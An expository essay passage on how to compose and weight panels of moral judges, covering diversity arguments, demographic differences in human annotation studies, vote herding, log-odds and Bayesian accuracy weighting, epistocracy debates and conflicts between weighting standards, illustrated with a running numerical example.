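The theorem is an even worse fit for a moral vote. Hong and Page's solvers build on each other's work and all agree on which solutions are better, whereas judges voting between V and W disagree about which is better and don't build on each other's votes. The model is more relevant to a committee that has agreed on its goals and is looking for a policy to meet them. Hong and Page also didn't necessarily mean demographic diversity. *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a University of Michigan press release about the research, says the study was about differences in how people represent and attack a problem.

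Page's "Diversity Prediction Theorem" applies more directly, because it is about averages. The squared error of a panel's average equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. This is true by algebra, but it doesn't imply that a more varied panel is more accurate, since replacing a judge changes both terms. For example, three judges had credences in V of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the dissenter had also said 0.9, the panel's squared error would be 0.01 instead of 0.13 if V is true, but 0.81 instead of 0.40 if W is true. Including the dissenter therefore lowers the expected squared error unless V is more than about 77% likely.

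### Harms that people notice

The argument from social position, which Coyne uses to support diverse panels, is also an argument about shared errors. If nobody on a panel uses a wheelchair or depends on benefits, every judge may miss the same harm, one that a wheelchair user or someone on benefits would notice.

*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes three kinds of diversity. A group has more egalitarian diversity the more evenly its members are spread across categories, more representative diversity the more closely it matches a population, and more normic diversity the more people it includes who differ from whatever type a society treats as the norm. People defend these ideals for different reasons, and confusing them can lead to unjustified conclusions. Hong and Page's model concerns egalitarian diversity, so it gives no reason to match a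 population. The argument from social position most naturally supports normic diversity, since people who fit the norm are the most likely to be on the panel already.

A study of AI-generated images offers some indirect evidence that people misjudge how things affect others. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each participant rated about 50 images for how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought other people would find them. Participants consistently expected others to see more harm than they saw themselves, although the gap varied between demographic groups. If those others were similar to the participants, this was an overestimate, which would be a reason to ask people directly instead of guessing on their behalf. But some participants may have been thinking of children or other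 vulnerable people who weren't in the study.

The argument is limited because someone can know about a harm without knowing how much it should count. A tenant may know far better than her landlord what eviction is like, but that doesn't mean she is better at weighing it against the landlord's rights. The argument also supports choosing categories to suit the decision. For a policy on public transport, disability and income are probably more important than age and gender, which organisers tend to use for quotas by default.

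### Do demographic groups judge differently?

Demographic categories can stand in for judges' moral views only if they predict those views. An organiser may want to use them because she usually knows her judges' ages and education before she knows anything about their moral views. Much of the recent evidence on whether the categories are predictive comes from research on AI systems, where developers pay large numbers of people to make judgements.

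The study closest to everyday moral judgement, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026), found very little difference between groups. The researchers asked 550 people, mostly from the US and UK, to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit it to an equally frightened team, and 90% advised hiding the fear. Across about 23,000 choices, the researchers counted how often people picked the option that expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Men chose the empathetic option 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest gap between any two sizeable groups was six percentage points. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

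These are averages over more than 2,000 dilemmas, though, so they can hide disagreement. Two groups could choose the empathetic option equally often overall but in different dilemmas. The study therefore shows that the groups had similar general tendencies, but not that they agreed on particular cases.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, did find differences between demographic groups. They used 1,000 ratings of how offensive a Reddit comment was and 1,000 of how polite an email was, both on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, men rated comments as slightly more offensive than women did (1.77 compared with 1.58, $p = 0.0099$). Ratings also varied by age and education ($p < 0.001$ for each). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. For offensiveness, Cramér's V, which runs from 0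 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, works out at about 0.12 for gender, 0.15 for age and 0.11 for education. Knowing a judge's age would therefore help only a little in predicting her rating.

Combining several characteristics may predict judgements better than using one at a time. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, trained models to predict whether individual people would label a text as hate speech or as toxic. They used labels from 2,316 people for the first task and 4,408 for the second. Their accuracy measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases:

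| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text and a separate output for each person | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Text and combined characteristics, simplest version | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Text and combined characteristics, best version | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Orlikowski and colleagues had earlier found no improvement when they used one characteristic at a time on the same toxicity data. Zhang and Çöltekin attribute this partly to the design of the earlier model, which needed more labels per person than the data contained.

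The same weakness affects the first row of the table, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the characteristics help. Zhang and Çöltekin also used different texts for training and testing, but mostly the same people. A full combination of characteristics such as age, race, education and politics may fit only a few people, so the model could have learned those individuals' habits instead of anything general about groups. This test doesn't show that an organiser could predict the views of people she hasn't met, as she needs to.

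Apart from the dilemmas, these studies asked for ratings of offensiveness, hate speech or safety, which are not moral verdicts. Someone can find a joke offensive and still think it would be wrong to ban it. Groups may also use the same scale differently. Zhang and Çöltekin counted any score above 0 as hateful or toxic, so a group that often gave very low positive scores would appear to find much more hate than a group that gave 0.

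Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, identify three reasons why people disagree about whether an AI system's output is safe. A person may misunderstand the task, for example by rating a dangerous question when told to rate the harmless answer. The rules may be ambiguous, or people may have different values. Oesterling and colleagues report that demographic groups differ systematically in which safety concerns they prioritise. Only a difference in values would give an organiser reason to treat the groups as having different moral outlooks. But safety ratings contain some moral judgement. In the image study, Wang and colleagues found that people's comments drew on moral ideas the instructions hadn't mentioned, including purity, which is related to disgust.

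The evidence for large demographic differences on explicitly moral questions is weak. In the Moral Machine experiment, participants chose who should live or die, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers checked reversed the direction of a preference. These results don't rule out sharp differences on questions that affect groups unequally, such as abortion or reparations. Most participants in the newer studies also appear to have been English speakers.

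### Choosing judges by moral outlook

Even when groups differ widely, most moral disagreement is within groups. In the running example, support for V is 60% in A, 40% in B and 20% in C, a much wider spread than in the study of everyday dilemmas, but group membership accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the population's votes. Two judges from A disagree with probability 0.48, compared with 0.56 for a judge from A and a judge from C. An organiser who looks for disagreement by recruiting from different groups therefore finds only slightly more of it.

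She could instead ask potential judges about their moral outlook and choose a group with varied answers. She might include both people who put rules before consequences and people who do the opposite, or people who differ in how much they value loyalty and authority. Zhang and Çöltekin's "socio-demographic" characteristics already include political ideology and, for toxicity, the importance of religion, which are closer to outlook than to demography. But ideology was not clearly a better predictor than demographic characteristics. In their best model, which places people who label texts alike close together, people with different levels of education were at least as far apart as people with different ideologies.

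An organiser who selects participants by moral outlook may end up choosing the result. If she reserves 50 seats for supporters of V and 50 for supporters of W, V's vote share will be 0.5 however much support it has outside the group. Selecting by a more general outlook weakens this effect but does not remove it. Suppose 80% of people who put consequences first favour V, but only 20% of those who put rules first do. Every ten seats she moves from the second outlook to the first then adds six votes for V. Demographic quotas can also shift the vote, but usually by less, because demographic categories are only weakly related to moral views.

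Another problem is that some outlooks are unusual because they are wrong. Including people who think their own race is superior gives a panel a wider range of moral views and less correlated errors, but those judges may do worse than chance. Applicants who want a seat can also misrepresent their outlook more easily than their age. Two people with opposite moral theories may both be well-off professionals who overlook the same harm, so variety of outlook doesn't replace variety of experience.

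Selecting people for their outlook seems most useful when the organiser wants arguments rather than votes. A discussion needs somebody to make the case for each serious view, however few people hold it, and the organiser can then poll a separate sample. Outlook is also useful for checking the votes. If V's supporters include both people who start from rules and people who start from consequences, a mistake in one way of thinking is less likely to explain the result.

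### When judges see each other's votes

Judges who begin with independent opinions can lose that independence if they find out what everyone else thinks. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,159 people. They used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, such as whether it was wrong not to tell a partner about being a millionaire. Each participant judged two dilemmas and rated her confidence. Most participants then saw a summary of the forum's verdicts, without any arguments, before judging again. Chen and colleagues called a judgement weakened if the participant changed her verdict or became less confident, and strengthened if she kept her verdict and became more confident:

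| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's verdicts | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts were split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The strengthening figures leave out participants who were already as confident as the scale allowed.

People in the minority shifted the most. Among those who saw only how the verdicts were split, 27.3% of minority judgements weakened, compared with 7.9% of majority judgements. When participants saw only how certain each side was, they tended to move towards a side when it was more confident. But when they also saw the split, only their own side's confidence was still clearly linked to weakening, with judgements weakening less often when that side was more certain. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority hold on to a correct view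 or protect a mistaken one from correction. They don't claim that the revised judgements were more accurate.

Even a few changes of mind could distort a credence. Suppose the organiser announces the 56–44 result and lets the judges vote again. Four supporters of W switch to V and one supporter of V switches to W, making the result 59–41. If the decision-maker treats the new votes as independent, each with an accuracy of 0.55, her credence in V rises from 0.92 to 0.97, although nobody has offered a new argument. Pooling the judges' stated credences has a similar problem, because judges may become more confident just from learning that others agree.

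The judges who switched weren't necessarily irrational. If other people's verdicts are evidence for the decision-maker, they are evidence for a judge too. But if a judge changes her vote because of the other votes, and the decision-maker counts it as a separate opinion, the decision-maker counts the same evidence twice. Arguments are different because they can give judges relevant information they didn't have. An organiser can hold a secret ballot first, let the judges discuss the question without revealing the totals, and then ask them to vote again. Discussion can still make their errors more alike, especially if one speaker is persuasive and wrong, so the organiser should keep both sets of votes and look at who changed their minds and why.

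## Weighting votes by a group's accuracy

Judges on a varied panel may make different mistakes, and some may make fewer than others. Accuracy weighting gives the more accurate judges more influence. A decision-maker could easily calculate the best weights if she knew how often each judge was right. In ethics she doesn't know this, and different plausible guesses can lead to opposite decisions.

### The log-odds rule

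Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how to combine the votes of people who want the same thing but differ in their ability to see how to get it, such as the three department heads who manage a firm. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same answer. It assumes that:

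- one of two answers is correct, and both were equally likely before the vote;
- both mistakes are equally costly;
- the judges vote independently;
- the decision-maker knows each judge's probability $p$ of being right.

The rule most likely to pick the correct answer is then a weighted majority in which each judge has the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the rule for updating on votes, rewritten with logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition. The answer with more total weight is therefore more probable. With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 55% of the time gets a weight of 0.20, one who is right 75% of the time gets 1.10, and one who tosses a coin gets 0. A judge who is right 45% of the time gets −0.20, so her vote for V is evidence for W.

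Shapley and Grofman's main example is a group of five people, two with an accuracy of 0.9 and three with 0.6. If one of the best two decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. Simple majority rule does slightly worse, at 87.7%. Under the best weights, the top two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which makes the group right 92.7% of the time. Including weaker judges can therefore make the group more accurate than its best member, provided they can't outvote the best judges too easily.

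A judge's weight depends only on her own accuracy, but her influence also depends on who else is voting. If three judges have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the first judge's accuracy rises to 0.65, any two judges outweigh the remaining one, so the best rule becomes a simple majority vote.

The first two assumptions matter less than they seem to. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) extends the result to decision-makers who have their own preferences and biases. Someone calculating expected choiceworthiness can add the log-odds of her prior to the total, then account for how bad each error would be through the value each view gives the option. The other two are harder to replace. Judges who share errors deserve less weight than the formula gives them, and the formula can't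 be used unless the judges' accuracies are known.

### One set of ballots, several accuracies

In the running example, judges from A are assumed to have an accuracy of 0.55, those from B 0.65 and those from C 0.75. No evidence supports these figures.

| Group | Accuracy | Weight per judge | Votes for V and W | Weight for V | Weight for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.20 | 51, 34 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
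| B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 4, 6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| C | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1, 4 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Total | | | 56, 44 | 13.8 | 14.9 |

The weighted vote share for V is 13.8/28.7, or 0.48. If the decision-maker uses this as her credence, the policy is worth −0.4 and she should reject it. But the log-odds weights come from a theory about probability that implies a different credence. V trails by 1.12 in total weight, so with an even prior the odds on V are $e^{-1.12}$, or about 0.33, and the credence is 0.25. The policy is then worth about −5.

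If the prior is even, the share and the probability always fall on the same side of 0.5, but they can still be far apart. Doubling every weight, which corresponds to accuracies of about 0.60, 0.78 and 0.90, leaves the share at 0.48 but lowers the probability to 0.10. The share doesn't change because dividing by the total weight discards how accurate the judges are overall. The probability is therefore the better measure for anyone who trusts the accuracies enough to use log-odds weights.

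If A is instead the more accurate group, with 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B and C, the weighted share for V rises to 0.58, the probability of V is above 0.99, and the policy passes easily, even though the ballots are the same. The result from the first set of figures is also sensitive to small changes. V would be more likely than W if C's accuracy were below about 0.67 instead of 0.75, and if one judge from C switched from W to V, the credence in V would jump from 0.25 to 0.75.

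If the groups' accuracies really are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, weighting the votes lowers the panel's chance of a wrong majority from about 8% to about 3.5%. But if every judge has an accuracy of 0.55, the same weights raise that chance from about 16% to 21%. So a decision-maker who is as likely to be wrong about the groups as right gains nothing by weighting them.

### Looking for an answer key

Shapley and Grofman anticipated the objection that nobody can measure competence and offered three replies. Where there may be no correct choice, we can define "correct" as what the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. For some questions, such as whether the price of gold will rise tomorrow, people have a track record. Where there is no record, the experts can rate each other, and a repeated calculation can combine the ratings.

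The first reply works if the votes are evidence about a community's beliefs, because the most accurate judge is then the one who knows the community best, but it doesn't help if they are evidence about moral truth. The second requires moral questions whose answers are already known, and the third requires raters who can recognise a good answer, so in ethics an organiser has to look for a substitute.

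**Agreement with experts.** She could have philosophers answer a set of moral questions and score the judges against them. *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a model of people who judge each other's competence, gives the relevant formula. If the expert is right with probability $q$ and the judge with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

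$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With experts who are right 60% of the time, a judge with an accuracy of 0.75 scores 0.55 and a judge with an accuracy of 0.55 scores 0.51. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04. With experts who are right 40% of the time, the scores are 0.45 and 0.49, so the less accurate judge scores higher. The organiser could correct the scores if she knew the experts' accuracy, $q$, but she doesn't know that any more than she knows the judges' accuracy, and the experiments on framing give little reason to assume that $q$ is high. The judges' errors probably aren't independent of the experts' errors either. A judge who learned her ethics from the experts' textbooks and repeats every answer would score 1, although she is only as accurate as they are.

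**Agreement with later moral opinion.** Nearly everyone now accepts that slavery was wrong, so an organiser could ask which kinds of people saw this early. This test assumes that moral opinion has improved rather than merely changed, which seems right about slavery but is harder to defend as a general rule. It also gives very few data points, and they are about people who have died. If a church condemned slavery a century before its neighbours did, its present members can claim little credit, and one right answer is weak evidence of how they would judge gene editing. Today's judges can't be tested this way until later opinion has settled the questions they are voting on.

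**Consistency and resistance to framing.** This is the only candidate that gives a firm result without an answer key, but it sets only an upper limit on accuracy. If a judge reverses her verdict when only the wording changes, exactly one of her two verdicts is right. A judge who does this on a fraction $f$ of questions can be right at most $1 - f/2$ of the time. For example, someone who reverses 30% of her verdicts has an accuracy of at most 0.85.

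The same reasoning applies to groups, such as the philosophers whose support for a gamble was 79% or 32% depending on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's wording. Their average accuracy over the two wordings was 55.5% if the gamble was right and 44.5% if it was wrong, which is close to chance either way. Non-philosophers' average accuracy was either 63% or 37%. The wording swayed them less, but nobody can say whether they were more or less accurate than the philosophers. Consistency sets no lower limit on accuracy, since a fanatic may give the same wrong answer every time.

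**Factual knowledge.** Tests of factual knowledge have answer keys, and knowledge should help when a moral verdict depends on facts, such as how much pain a fish can feel. Romaniega Sancho would rely mainly on tests of epistemic rationality, meaning how well people fit their beliefs to the evidence, and add knowledge of the subject. He warns that intelligence is a poor substitute. In one experiment he cites, people who were better with numbers drew more accurate conclusions from a table of figures about a skin treatment, but when the same figures were about banning guns, answers split along party lines and the most numerate did worse. A later replication confirmed that people reasoned towards the conclusion they wanted, but found less clear evidence that numeracy made this worse. Romaniega Sancho also accepts that the means to an agreed end can be easier to settle than the end itself, and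 V and W may disagree about ends.

### Scoring judges by how much they agree

Another family of methods uses only the judges' answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate clinicians' error rates from their conflicting assessments of the same patients, without knowing who was right. In the 1980s the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and his colleagues developed cultural consensus theory, which estimates both a culture's shared beliefs and how well each informant knows them. In rough outline, the methods work like this:

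1. Ask every judge the same set of questions and take the majority's answers as a provisional key.
2. Score each judge by how often she agrees with the key.
3. Give better-scoring judges more weight and work out the key again.
4. Repeat until the key and the weights stop changing.

Frequent agreement between judges is a sign of knowledge if they err independently and are mostly better than chance. Two people who know the answers to yes-or-no questions will agree more often than two who guess, who will agree only half the time.

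It stops being one if the judges share an error. Imagine ten judges and ten moral questions. Seven of the judges share a prejudice that gives them the wrong answer to six questions, and they get the other four right. The remaining three judges lack the prejudice and get everything right. The majority's answers become the provisional key, so the key is wrong on six questions. Scoring the judges against it gives:

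| | The seven | The three |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 100% |
| Agreement with the key | 100% | 40% |
| Weight | 2.40 | −0.34 |

(A perfect score would give an infinite weight, so the calculation adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record.)

The three good judges now have negative weights, so their votes count as evidence against whatever they favour. The second round produces the same key with more confidence. On each of the six questions, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are more than 50 million to 1. Nothing changes after that, so the procedure stops.

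The mistake is the assumption that the judges' errors are independent, not the calculation. Under that assumption, seven judges with an accuracy of 0.4 would almost never give identical answers to ten questions, so competence explains the agreement much better. Asking more questions of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

An organiser could easily do this by accident in the running example. If every question divided the groups as V and W do, A's judges would agree with the panel's majority 60% of the time, B's 40% and C's 20%. A would score highest because it makes up 85% of the panel. Treating these agreement rates as accuracies would reverse the votes of B and C and raise the credence in V above 0.999.

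This is consistent with the aim of cultural consensus theory, in which "competence" means knowledge of what a culture believes. If most members share a prejudice, that prejudice is part of the right answer. The theory also requires enough agreement to suggest a single set of shared beliefs. A 56–44 split probably doesn't show that, although newer versions of the theory allow for subcultures with different answers. So these methods suit an organiser who wants to know what a community thinks, but they can mislead one who wants to know whether the community is right.

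### Extra votes for the competent

Political philosophers have long argued about accuracy weighting, usually in connection with elections. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving every adult a vote and educated people more than one. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), finds two motives for this plan. Mill wanted to stop the largest class from passing laws in its own interest without persuading anyone else, and he thought political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. According to *Rejecting Mill on Plural Votes* (2013), Mill's plan gave the educated enough extra influence to protect themselves from the laws of the uneducated class, but not enough to pass laws favouring their own class.

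Estlund thinks Mill's plan is hard to answer because it already accommodates the best reply to rule by the wise. Aristotle had argued that the wisest few individuals may decide better together with others than alone. This supports including the others in the discussion, or at most giving them some votes, but not giving everyone the same number. Mill's test is also easy to check, because people can find out who has a degree even when they disagree about who is wise.

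The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and defends epistocracy, a system in which political power legally depends partly on knowledge. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about one of his articles, explains that in his book on voting he argues only that uninformed and irrational people should choose not to vote, whereas in the article he argues that the law shouldn't let them. Estlund had objected that being an expert doesn't entitle anyone to be the boss. Brennan replies that knowing more doesn't give a person the right to rule, but that other people have a claim not to be ruled by someone incompetent.

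That argument is about power, so it applies to panels whose votes carry authority. A panel consulted only for evidence has no power over anyone, so its organiser need only ask whether competent people are right more often.

Romaniega Sancho's weighted majority rule resembles Mill's plan in that nobody loses their vote. A voter with accuracy $p$ gets the weight

$$w = 1 + (W-1)\,p^k + \varepsilon$$

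where $W$ is the largest weight allowed, $k$ controls how steeply the weight rises with accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error in measuring it. Every weight lies between 1 and $W$. He avoids log-odds weights because they turn negative for voters who are worse than chance, and people would hardly accept a system that counted their votes backwards. Giving them no vote at all might express disrespect.

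He proves that with a suitable $k$, a large enough $W$ and small enough errors, a very large electorate of independent voters will almost surely choose correctly, even if most of them do worse than chance, as long as some fixed share do better. Suppose 90% of voters are right 45% of the time and the rest are right 70% of the time. With equal votes, a large electorate will nearly always be wrong, but it will nearly always be right if each vote from the better group counts more than 2.25 times as much. The theorem assumes, however, that measurement errors are only random noise around the right weight, so it doesn't cover a test that systematically favours the wrong people.

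### The demographic objection

Estlund objects that a test of competence may also select for biases. He grants that a better-educated population would tend to rule more wisely, but denies that this justifies giving more votes to the people who happen to be educated now, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways. For instance, if the people who seek education are more racist than average, and remain so afterwards, their racism could cancel out the benefit of what they learned. In societies where degrees go disproportionately to certain races and classes, extra votes for graduates would amplify those groups' biases.

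Like defenders of public justification, Estlund wants arrangements that all reasonable people could accept, so he only has to show that a reasonable person could suspect graduates of being more biased, not that they are. A decision-maker forming a credence should lower her estimate of the graduates' accuracy in response to a reasonable suspicion, but she can still give them more weight.

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, offer a version that applies to her too. They compare competence to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to those at high risk. Similarly, competence can make each person who has it vote better than they otherwise would, even if competent people don't vote better than everyone else. Their example is people who follow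 politics because their affluent friends admire it. Having such friends may also shape their ethical beliefs, and therefore their votes, independently of what they know.

In a hypothetical case, education raises anyone's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the people who get educated would otherwise have been right 50% of the time, while the others are right 58% of the time. The educated are then right 55% of the time and are still the worse judges. Finding out whether this is happening requires knowing which votes were correct.

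Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect competent voters to be right more often, though they add that this is no argument for universal suffrage either. Their conclusion may be slightly too strong for a decision-maker who has to choose a number. If she is confident that competence helps and has no idea which way the groups' other differences bias their votes, the possible biases cancel out in her estimate, and she should expect competent voters to be right slightly more often. But she usually has some idea of the direction. On a question about taxing wealth, for example, it would be strange to ignore that graduates earn more.

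In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed*, Brennan (2018) replies to two versions of the objection. The first is that unequal representation of demographic groups is unfair in itself. He answers that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for everyone. The second is that epistocracy would help the advantaged and harm the disadvantaged. He argues that certain forms of epistocracy avoid this problem entirely.

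One remedy is to correct the weights for demography, which keeps the competence test but prevents it from shifting influence between classes. Suppose a population is half rich and half poor, and a panel of 100 judges matches it. Forty of the rich judges and ten of the poor ones pass the test. Of those who pass, 60% of the rich and 20% of the poor favour V. If the organiser counts only their votes, V gets 26 out of 50, or 0.52. If the organiser also gives each class half of the total weight, V gets 0.40 and the policy fails.

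As with volunteers, extra weight won't make the ten poor people who passed the test typical of the poor. It also can't remove any bias that comes with being good at the test, since everyone still in the count has passed it. Still, the correction seems worth making whenever an organiser uses such a test, because class and race are among the most likely sources of bias and are easy to measure.

### A group's average and its members

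The running example gives every judge from C the same weight. If the decision-maker knows nothing about a judge except her group, the group's average is the right accuracy to use for her vote. But the accuracies of members of different groups usually overlap a great deal. If two groups average 0.55 and 0.60, and individual accuracies within each have a standard deviation of 0.1, a random member of the worse group is more accurate than a random member of the better one about 36% of the time.

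Information about individual judges can therefore matter more than information about the group. Suppose C's average accuracy of 0.75 comes from three judges who are right 95% of the time and two who are right 45% of the time, and only one of the five voted for V. The group's average and vote count are the same whichever judge that was. But the credence in V is 0.41 if she was one of the more accurate judges, and about 0.001 if she was one of the less accurate ones, because all three of the more accurate judges then favoured W.

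Group weights may also be unfair, at least if the votes carry authority. An excellent judge from group A gets a low weight because of other people's mistakes, and she can't raise it by being right. An organiser who has individual scores should use them, and rely on the group average only when a judge's own record is short.

### Shrinking the weights towards equality

Statisticians have a standard way to combine a short record with a general expectation. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study judges who have each answered $m$ test questions and got $k$ of them right. Putting the raw score $k/m$ into the log-odds formula gives a judge who got three out of three an infinite weight. The Bayesian version is

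$$w = \log\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like the numbers of right and wrong answers that every judge has before the test. They represent what the decision-maker expects of judges in general, and larger values make the weights more equal.

Berend and Kontorovich tested several rules on simulated panels of five judges. In one experiment, the raw scores produced worse decisions than a more cautious rule until each judge had answered about 13 questions. In a second, where the judges' accuracies could be anything from 0 to 1, the raw scores did worse until about 60 questions. The Bayesian rule did best throughout the second experiment, where its assumptions about the judges were correct.

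In the running example, $\alpha = 11$ and $\beta = 9$, which means the decision-maker expects an accuracy of 0.55 and holds that expectation as firmly as if it came from 20 questions. Each judge from A then gets 11 out of 20 on a test, each judge from B 13 and each judge from C 15. These scores match the original accuracies of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, but the formula now discounts them because they come from a short record. If the test is only loosely related to moral judgement, as a test of factual knowledge would be, the decision-maker can discount the scores further by treating the test's 20 questions as if they were four.

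| How she treats the test | A | B | C | Credence in V | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at face value | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −5.1 |
| As 20 questions | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | +3.6 |
| As 4 questions | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.87 | +7.3 |
| Ignored | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 | +8.3 |

Even the mildest discount reverses the decision. The credences are still calculated as if the judges err independently, so they are all too far from 0.5, but reducing every judge's weight by the same proportion would not change their order.

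With no test questions, $k$ and $m$ are both 0 and the formula gives every judge the same weight. An organiser with no answer key for moral questions is in roughly this position. Indirect evidence, such as a judge's consistency or her knowledge of the relevant facts, can justify a small departure from equal weights. The size of that departure depends on how many moral test questions the decision-maker thinks the evidence is equivalent to. She has to guess that number, and should do so before she sees how each group voted.

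## Choosing a composition when the standards conflict

Four ways of weighting the same 100 ballots have produced four vote shares for V. Two of them favour the policy and two count against it:

| Weighting | Vote share for V | Value of the policy | What it aims at | What the organiser needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per judge | 0.56 | +1.2 | Equal treatment of the judges, or accuracy when nobody knows who is more reliable | Only the ballots | The groups that volunteer most have the most influence |
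| Population | 0.52 | +0.4 | A match with the reference population | Each group's share of that population | Volunteers may think differently from the rest of their group |
| Equal group | 0.40 | −2 | Protecting small groups from permanent defeat | Which groups to recognise | The result depends on where she draws the groups and on a few judges |
| Accuracy | 0.48 | −0.4 | The best chance of a correct answer | How often each group is right about morality | Without an answer key, a wrong guess can reverse the result |

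The results differ because group A is the most favourable to V and its share of the influence depends on the weighting. That share is 85% when every judge counts once, 70% under population weighting, 59% under accuracy weighting and 33% under equal group weighting.

One set of weights can serve two of these aims only by luck. Suppose judges from A are right 55% of the time and everyone errs independently. Counting each judge once then gives the best estimate of the truth if judges from B and C are also right 55% of the time. Population weights give the best estimate if judges from B and C are right about 62% of the time. Equal group weights give the best estimate only if judges from B are right 85% of the time and judges from C are right 97% of the time.

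An organiser with a single purpose can ignore much of the table. Population weights suit her if she wants to know what a community believes, and roughly equal votes if she wants evidence about moral truth but has no answer key. The conflict is hardest to avoid when she wants the panel to supply both evidence and authority, which Coyne thinks juries can do.

Other work on voting suggests that a method meeting every standard is unlikely. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) examine whether methods give consistent answers to connected questions, resist manipulation through strategic voting and track the truth. Many methods do poorly on at least one of these criteria. Dietrich and List think taking the median works reasonably well overall, though imperfectly.

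If the organiser averages the three judges' credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the third judge can lower the result from 0.63 to 0.60 by reporting 0. If the organiser takes the median instead, the result is 0.9 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by exaggerating but also has no influence. The median is even cruder on a simple ballot, where a 56–44 vote for V gives it a credence of 1.

Unequal weights also give people an incentive to lie about which group they belong to. Under equal group weighting, a judge from A who passed as a member of C would have about 14 times as much influence.

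### Voting on the weights

An organiser who can't choose a weighting might ask the judges to choose one. Suppose they all understand the table, and each votes for a weighting that produces the decision she favours. The 56 judges who favour V will choose one vote per judge or population weighting, and the 44 who favour W will choose one of the other two.

The organiser now needs weights to count this second vote. The weightings that pass the policy win by 56 to 44 if she counts each judge once, and with 52% of the total if she uses population weights. But the weightings that reject the policy win with 60% if she uses equal group weights, and with 52% if she uses accuracy weights. Whichever weighting she starts with, the second vote leads to the same decision as the first.

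A third vote, on how to count the second, would have the same problem. Someone also has to decide who takes part and which weightings are on the ballot. *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions* (2021) makes a similar point about settling a question through a series of majority votes between two options, where an agenda-setter or some other procedure has to choose the proposals or their order.

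The organiser could hold the vote on weights before anyone knows how the groups lean. The judges would then have to vote on principle, which is an improvement, but she would still need a way to count their votes.

Assigning weights to the standards themselves can narrow the disagreement without ending it. Suppose one adviser gives equal group weighting a weight of 0.1, splits the rest evenly among the other three standards, and gets a credence of 0.51. Another gives it 0.4 and gets 0.47. This shrinks the gap from 16 percentage points to about 4, but the advisers still disagree about the policy. Eventually a person or an existing law has to settle the matter, and whoever does so should be able to defend the choice without appealing to the vote it makes possible.

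### Which procedures people accept

Surveys suggest that people judge procedures partly by their results. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 people in the US what they thought of mechanisms for resolving moral conflicts, such as democracy and debate, and respondents generally approved of them. One version of the questions described a future society in which everyone was "much smarter than the smartest people today", had their physical needs met, considered all perspectives and wanted the best solution.

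In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to eliminate this agreement by changing the question. It hardly changed when they reversed the order of the answers or asked how good the result would be. But it fell when they told respondents that the mechanism would go against their view of abortion or that the decision-makers had different political or moral views, and when they reminded them that decision-makers have flaws. Replacing the wise future humans with equally wise and benevolent AI systems reduced it much further.

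Hobbhahn and Landgrebe are encouraged that people can agree more on ways to resolve moral conflicts than on the moral questions themselves. That may be right, but it is easy to approve of "democracy" when nobody has said how to weight the votes. The respondents didn't have to choose between weightings, and someone who likes both democracy and debate could still reject any of the four.

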